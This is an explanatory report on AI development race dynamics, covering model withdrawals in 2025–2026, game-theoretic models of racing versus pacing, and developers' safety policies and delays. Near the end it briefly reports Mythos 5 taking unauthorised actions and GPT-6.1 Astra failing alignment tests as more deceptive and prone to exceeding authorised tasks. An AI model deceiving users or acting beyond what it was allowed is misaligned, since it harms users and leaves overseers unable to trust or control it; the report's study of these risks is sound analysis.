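On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT app. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better in almost every respect, but many users wanted GPT-4o back. Some had built working routines around it, and others had become attached to its warm manner and wrote about the change as though they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

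The episode shows that some people don't regard a better assistant as a replacement for the one they know, but it doesn't show that they could have stopped a determined company. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it saw a danger, so it lost little by giving in. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

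### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The largest withdrawal so far began with a government order. Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday evening, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version.

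The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A member of parliament quoted in Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) said that researchers in Britain had been studying it and that companies and hospitals there had been testing it. But Fable had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it.

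Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale, at a lower price than Fable, according to The Next Web. A week into the shutdown, software developers were testing combinations of other models to get close to Fable's performance, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The shutdown showed European companies that a foreign government could cut off their supplier, but most still put performance ahead of independence from American technology, according to researchers and analysts cited in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

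The most organised public pressure to restore access came from computer security specialists. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter that had more than 40 signatures by the Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, and that other models, including Chinese ones, could do what had alarmed the government. Venture capitalists and technology leaders warned that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

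European politicians were more divided about what they wanted. Geert Wilders, who leads a far-right Dutch party, asked for Fable back. Others called for Europe to build its own models, and the European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

A few people may have been glad of the interruption. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, speculated that people who fear an AI catastrophe, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, would welcome anything that slowed development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

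Anthropic had its own reasons to settle quickly. It had filed for a stock-market listing at the start of June, and Bove pointed out that investors would worry about a company whose models the government could turn off at will. Its executives negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

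The government said it relented because Anthropic had dealt with the risk. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to tell them quickly about serious failures of its safeguards. Lutnick wrote that it had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn't be opaque* complained that the agreements behind the reversal remained largely a mystery, so it is hard to say how much the outside pressure mattered.

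This episode gives some support to the view that coordination is easier than the general argument implies. A government removed the most capable AI model on public sale within hours, and got a stronger safeguard from the developer in under three weeks. Anthropic survived comfortably, and its revenue rose 47% in the quarter that began on the day Fable returned. But the safeguard may not have been worth much. Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If that is right, the government withdrew a valuable product over a very small danger and did nothing about rival models that posed the same danger.

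### Losing one assistant and losing all of them

In all three cases, people could switch to another assistant. Italian programmers still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. GPT-4o's admirers had GPT-5, and Fable's users had several models that were nearly as good. The cases therefore show the effect of losing one assistant, which is probably much smaller than the effect of losing all of them. In the March survey, users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the average user can easily swap one tool for another.

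A general halt would be less damaging in one respect, however, because nobody would fall behind a rival who still had the product. Much of the opposition in June was about falling behind. Stamos feared that American defenders would lose their best tool while attackers kept theirs, and investors feared that Chinese developers would catch up. A halt that covered everyone would remove both objections, but it would be difficult to achieve because people can download some Chinese models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off.

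The consumer survey comes closer to measuring the cost of a general halt because it was about giving up every AI tool at once. But the period was only a month, and each respondent could assume that everyone else would keep using AI. A programmer could put off difficult work for a month or ask a colleague who still had an assistant. In a year-long general halt, the colleague would have no assistant either, and employers who had stopped training beginners would have to resume training them.

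## How competition between developers rewards speed

A developer that stops falls behind its rivals unless they all stop too. Whether this keeps everyone racing depends on how much more a developer earns by being ahead and how dangerous it believes racing is. A game with invented profits shows how these two factors interact.

### A game between two companies

Two companies each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or pace. If both pace, each earns 6. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. If both race, each earns 5. Any racing, by one company or both, also brings a chance r of a disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. Multiplying the earnings by the chance of escaping disaster gives a company's average payoff:

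| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 6 | 2(1 − r) |
| Company races | 10(1 − r) | 5(1 − r) |

If the rival races, the company does better by racing too, because the chance of disaster is the same either way and it would lose customers by pacing. If the rival paces, the company can expect 6 from pacing and 10(1 − r) from racing, where r is the chance of disaster if it races, so racing is better only while r is below 0.4.

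When r is below 0.4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 0.3, both race and each can expect 3.5, although each would get 6 if both paced. When r is above 0.4, they are in an assurance game. Neither would start racing if both were pacing, but neither would stop first if both were racing.

Companies can't observe r, so their behaviour depends on what they believe about it. If new evidence convinced both companies that r was 0.5 rather than 0.3, they could keep an agreement to pace without inspectors or fines, as long as each trusted the other. The higher they believe r to be, the less trust they need. At r = 0.5, a company should pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same, but at r = 0.7 that threshold falls to about 23%.

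The 40% cutoff depends on the invented earnings. If a lone racer earned 7 instead of 10, the cutoff would fall to 14%. The more valuable a lead is, the more danger a company will knowingly accept to get it.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found the same split in a model of two countries deciding whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. A country that races has a better chance of reaching AGI first, but if either country races, the added danger harms both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that harm is smaller than the value of finishing first multiplied by the extra chance of doing so. If the harm is larger, they are in an assurance game. The researchers also modeled a race over many rounds, with AGI arriving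 at a random time. If careful development brought more benefit than racing in the meantime, cooperation was easier to sustain when AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. Countries that put off an agreement until AGI looks close may therefore find it harder to keep.

In both games, a second racer adds no danger. If each racing company instead added its own independent chance r of disaster, a company whose rival races would earn 2(1 − r) by pacing and 5(1 − r)² by racing, so above r = 0.6 it should pace whatever the rival does. Mark Zuckerberg would then be right that self-interest is enough to restrain each company, but each would have to believe that its own racing was more likely than not to destroy it.

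### Rivalry, the number of teams and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race in which developers, like real ones, differ in ability and can choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is a success with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

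A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each sets its level of precaution, s, at µ/(en), capped at 1. A team keeps cutting precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. The benefit of getting ahead doesn't shrink in the same way, so every team cuts further.

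The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when µ is 2, which means capability can affect a team's score up to twice as much as safety can.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

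Extra teams and extra enmity between them make disaster more likely here, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take big risks, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team will drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead if it sees that the second is very close. Teams that know none of the capabilities can't tell when the race is close.

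These results have exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. And if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

The danger of shared knowledge also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage determines who wins. Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reports that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. Armstrong and colleagues studied the most decisive case possible, in which the highest score always wins. The market for AI assistants is less decisive, since several developers with slightly weaker models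 earn billions of dollars, but a race to build the first AI that could take over research or win a war might be that decisive.

### Spending on speed or on safety

A developer can devote its researchers and computing power to getting ahead or to making its systems safe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, investing in speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

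The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that they do so because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Tan, whose model relies on the same reasoning, calls this situation the "suicide region". If these models are right, an executive who warns about catastrophe while building the technology as fast as possible may be both sincere and rational.

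Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are fewer companies than the critical number, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety that the risk falls. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

Restraint by one company looks more useful in the Chicago model than in the payoff table. In the table, a company that commits to pacing while r is below 0.4 just gives its rival the chance to earn 10. In the Chicago model, a company that convincingly commits to safety reduces the pressure on its rivals, so they slow down too and everyone can end up better off. The general argument for coordination assumes that rivals continue at full speed when one developer holds back. If they would slow down a little, unilateral restraint could do some good without an agreement. But rivals have to believe the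 commitment, and they may not if the company can cancel it at its next board meeting. Companies may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

Economists disagree about whether adding competitors increases the danger. Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote the Chicago model, found the opposite of its result in a different model, in which each player chooses how far to push a dangerous activity. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of activity are stable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make companies deploy AI too early or too late, the latter because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments for free. Merging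 developers might therefore do little for safety unless only one remained.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much competition shortens the period of AI takeoff. In its main calculation, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The paper applies the same model to an accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord does not slow the race in the model, because each laboratory can still put as much of its effort into research as it likes. The final prize the laboratories compete for excludes profits from serving customers, so the calculation captures only part of the incentive that assistants create.

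### When companies might pace without an agreement

Developers watch one another and can change speed at any time, so each can reward a rival for slowing down or retaliate if it races. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention.

In the model, two companies each choose how fast their capabilities grow, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. When the more capable one goes above it, both face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet. The hazard rate may rise with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard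 at once, because the dangerous capability already exists and safety needs time to catch up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Before any disaster, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Here α measures how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both companies gain when they advance together. In the paper's illustrations, α is 2 and β is 1. If only one company advances by a unit, its profits rise to about 7.4 times what they were, and its rival's fall to about 37% of what they were. If both advance by a unit, each company's profits rise to about 2.7 times what they were.

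The results are easiest to follow when the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold:

| Hazard rate | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is how much faster both companies' profits grow when both race than when both pace. If the hazard rate is below this cutoff, racing is worth the danger to each company. No threat or promise can then sustain permanent pacing, because either company can secure at least the racing payoff on its own.

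The upper cutoff applies to a company that is ahead. It can stay at the safety threshold until its rival catches up, which gives both a period without danger. If the rival races regardless, the rival's progress would have happened anyway, so the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down. Above the upper cutoff, a period of safety is worth more than the lost growth, so the leader should slow down for a while even if it expects nothing in return.

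With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If a unit of time is a year, the chance of disaster in the first year of racing would have to reach about 39% before pacing became possible, and about 63% before mutual racing broke down. The cutoffs are high because profits in the example grow so fast. If pacing reduced companies' profit growth by only five percentage points a year, it could hold at a hazard rate of about 5% a year.

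The faster a developer's profits rise with capability, the more danger it will accept before it slows down. Profits may rise more slowly with capability than the competition between developers suggests, though, because many business customers are content with an older and cheaper model.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a company slightly ahead of its rival considers waiting at the threshold. If the rival will pace after catching up, waiting leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race no matter what, waiting lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%, which is enough to make the leader race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about profits, and note that any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier. A leader even slightly worried about harm to other people might accept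 the 1.5% loss.

Faster safety research favours pacing because companies that stay at the threshold can then grow faster. But mutual racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as companies can race, provided the hazard rate rises steadily with distance above the threshold.

If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the companies would have to give up a lot of growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and they would still be in danger for most of the wait. They would therefore keep racing even if each fully expected the other to cooperate. This means an agreement can come too late to be worth keeping, even if the disaster has not yet happened.

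### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Developers don't reveal everything they have built. Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between when a company develops a model and when it deploys it. During the lag, the rival can't see the new model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger. A company that secretly starts racing keeps its head start even if the rival retaliates as soon as it finds out.

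Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard rate is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the rate is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the illustrative numbers above, the discount rate from the paper's examples and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the formula allows a lag of about seven months. At a hazard rate of 0.6, it allows about one month. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to follow their unreleased work, and give METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as an example. Publishing test results only when a model goes on sale would not shorten the lag.

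Monitoring and trust also matter in an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which assumes that a company that stops can't start again. If news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both companies may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each thinks it too likely that the other is "crazy" and will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. At high levels, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. A chief executive who calls a rival reckless may be sincere, but also makes it harder for that rival to believe that restraint is possible.

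These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, so they learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see a rival speed up and retaliate. A public ranking of AI models might therefore encourage corner-cutting, while inspections that confirm a developer is keeping to an agreed speed could support pacing. But in Tan's model, checks on research slow the race during development and make it less stable near the end, when one side could break away.

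### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play a race game for money to find out how people behave. They recruited 471 people and analysed the decisions of 338.

Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split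 the prize.

A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The differences between the 10% group and the others were fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they detected no difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

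Some Unsafe play was a sensible response to the rules, even at a maximum risk of 90%. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. So the low-risk group had no dilemma, while the other two groups had a strong joint interest in safety. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that choice carried only a 10% risk in a nine-round race, and it raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

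Players also seemed to copy their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe.

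The experiment gives weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, than for the idea that people match a rival's recklessness. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

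The researchers looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in another experiment. Every player had a rival, so it is unclear from the results how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. The 10% group also took part later than the others and had a different mix of nationalities. Above all, players who took risks endangered only themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. A developer who ignores harm to outsiders has less reason to be cautious than these players did, but also has far more to lose than £2.

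*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models as players and extended it to more than two companies. The strongest models followed more extreme and less varied policies than people did, so simulated races between AI players may not predict well how human executives would behave.

### Applying the models to real developers

Nobody knows r, and estimates of related dangers vary widely. In late 2025, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of risk, compare their answers and revise them. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and the industry could survive that.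 The paper also cites a forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was about 3%.

Both figures are below the 0.4 cutoff in the payoff table. That doesn't show that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the cutoff depends on invented earnings and the people who run these companies care about more than profits. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects that description and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the choice between racing and pausing depends on the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. People who accept the same theory but estimate these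 quantities differently will disagree about whether a treaty needs penalties or just trust.

Disagreement between the companies about r is a bigger problem. Suppose one company in the payoff table thinks r is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.6. The optimist races whatever the other company does. The pessimist would pace if the optimist did, but knows the optimist will race, and so expects 2 from racing and only 0.8 from pacing. Both therefore race, even though the pessimist thinks disaster is more likely than not. Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that the two countries judge the risks and benefits alike, which they list as a limitation. Uncertainty about where the danger begins, discussed later in this report, is another source of disagreement.

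A shared judgement is harder to reach when there are more developers. If five companies each have an 80% chance of concluding that the danger is above the cutoff, and they judge independently, all five will reach that conclusion only about a third of the time. Trust also becomes harder. At r = 0.5, a company with one rival needed to be 60% sure that the rival wouldn't race. If it has four rivals and any one of them could spoil the arrangement by racing, it needs to be about 88% sure of each. Public evidence creates common knowledge, so it could help with both judgement and trust.

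A pact might also leave some developers out. Suppose the leading American companies agree to slow down and a Chinese developer doesn't join. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the most capable model, so a developer that is behind adds none until it catches up. If the Chinese developer needs six months at full speed to reach the leaders' present level, and the leaders advance at half speed, it will catch up after a year. That gives safety researchers a year to make progress. If the Chinese developer also fears going beyond the safety threshold, it may slow down when it catches up. If not, the others have to choose between racing again and falling behind. A pact would last longer if the outsiders made much of their progress by copying the leaders, since slower leaders would give them less to copy.

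The one-year estimate holds only if models behind the leaders are harmless. This assumption is more plausible for loss of control than for misuse, because a criminal can do damage with a system well short of the best. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, make this limitation more serious. A pact can stop its members from releasing such models, but it can't recall copies people already have or stop an outsider from releasing its own.

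Openness could also weaken the incentive to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every laboratory immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities, they all slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can gain a lead by working faster. Open-weight releases fall far short of this, because a developer can publish a finished model while keeping its methods secret, and can wait to publish until it has begun work on a better one.

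## What single companies have done when caution was costly

Individual developers sometimes hold back at a cost to themselves. In 2026 Anthropic kept a model off general sale for about four months and later put off training another, and OpenAI cancelled a release it had planned for October. But both companies have written safety policies that could let them relax some of their own precautions if a competitor acts recklessly.

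### Safety policies with exceptions for competitors

A developer's safety policy lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it will take before training or releasing a model that has them. The company writes the policy, can change it, and judges its own compliance.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it would significantly add to existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up a new one. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

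Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI wrote that if another developer released such a model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It must also announce the change publicly, ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

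OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unsafe release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could lower it. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, a refusal by ChatGPT stops few attackers. That reasoning makes sense for one company alone, but Carlsmith's warning about small risks adding up applies if several developers relax their filters for the same reason. Staying more protective than a rival is also easy if the rival has no safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI announced it.

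Anthropic started from a stricter position. It published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The May 2025 version still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its promises were conditional. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL).

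Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy by then, giving technical reasons for the changes. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without the detailed ASL-4 tests it had promised in 2023, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic has a rigorous process for changing its commitments.

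The February 2026 rewrite, by contrast, was a response to competition. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the new approach was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

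In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it often could not tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved towards promoting AI and away from regulating it. And some of the precautions Anthropic expected to need were beyond any single company. A RAND report had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

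An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will respond to competitors. It promises delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The appendix was still in version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect in July.

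These promises resemble the conditional waiting in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and secrecy can undermine them in the same way. The second promise no longer applies if Anthropic cannot confirm the precautions of even one competitor. If several developers are close together and one of them is careless or secretive, neither promise requires Anthropic to wait, though Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April revision that it may still choose to.

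It is also hard to tell when a model is highly capable in this sense. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, and covered only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, so METR's result does not establish whether Anthropic has reached it.

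GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that, on balance, it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, though many readers had taken them as unconditional. The rewrite kept the safeguards already in use and withdrew a promise about models not yet built. It is still fairly strong evidence for the general argument, because the developer that first bound itself in this way decided that it could not do so alone at the level of danger where the promise would matter most.

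### Mythos, February to June 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Anthropic had much more to lose when it held back Mythos from February to June 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

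While Anthropic withheld Mythos, competitors kept selling their own models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The delay did Anthropic no obvious financial harm, since the company was valued at $965 billion during that time. It could also still use Mythos itself and share it with selected organisations for cyber defence. Despite the restrictions, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

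Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, and the selected organisations could check some of what it did. But they had to rely on Amodei for the February starting date and the size of the lost lead.

Anthropic held back again that summer, this time after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

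### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

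OpenAI's caution with GPT-6.1 Astra meant that it missed a launch in a busy season. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier and followed it with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, Astra 6.2, in November, according to TheZvi's *AI #196*. Anyone could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra had not gone on sale, but the explanation depended on OpenAI's internal tests and what reporters learned about them.

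OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this model back. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and customers would have noticed. The episode shows that OpenAI will delay a model whose faults customers are likely to notice, but it gives less evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that worked well for customers and endangered only the public.

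### The pretraining delay announced in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works and that a thief would need in order to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision, and he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

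According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

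Existing products stayed on sale and research continued during Anthropic's pretraining delay, which is largely why Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay had so little effect on the wider danger. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even so, dangerous capabilities arrive only about one day later for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits.

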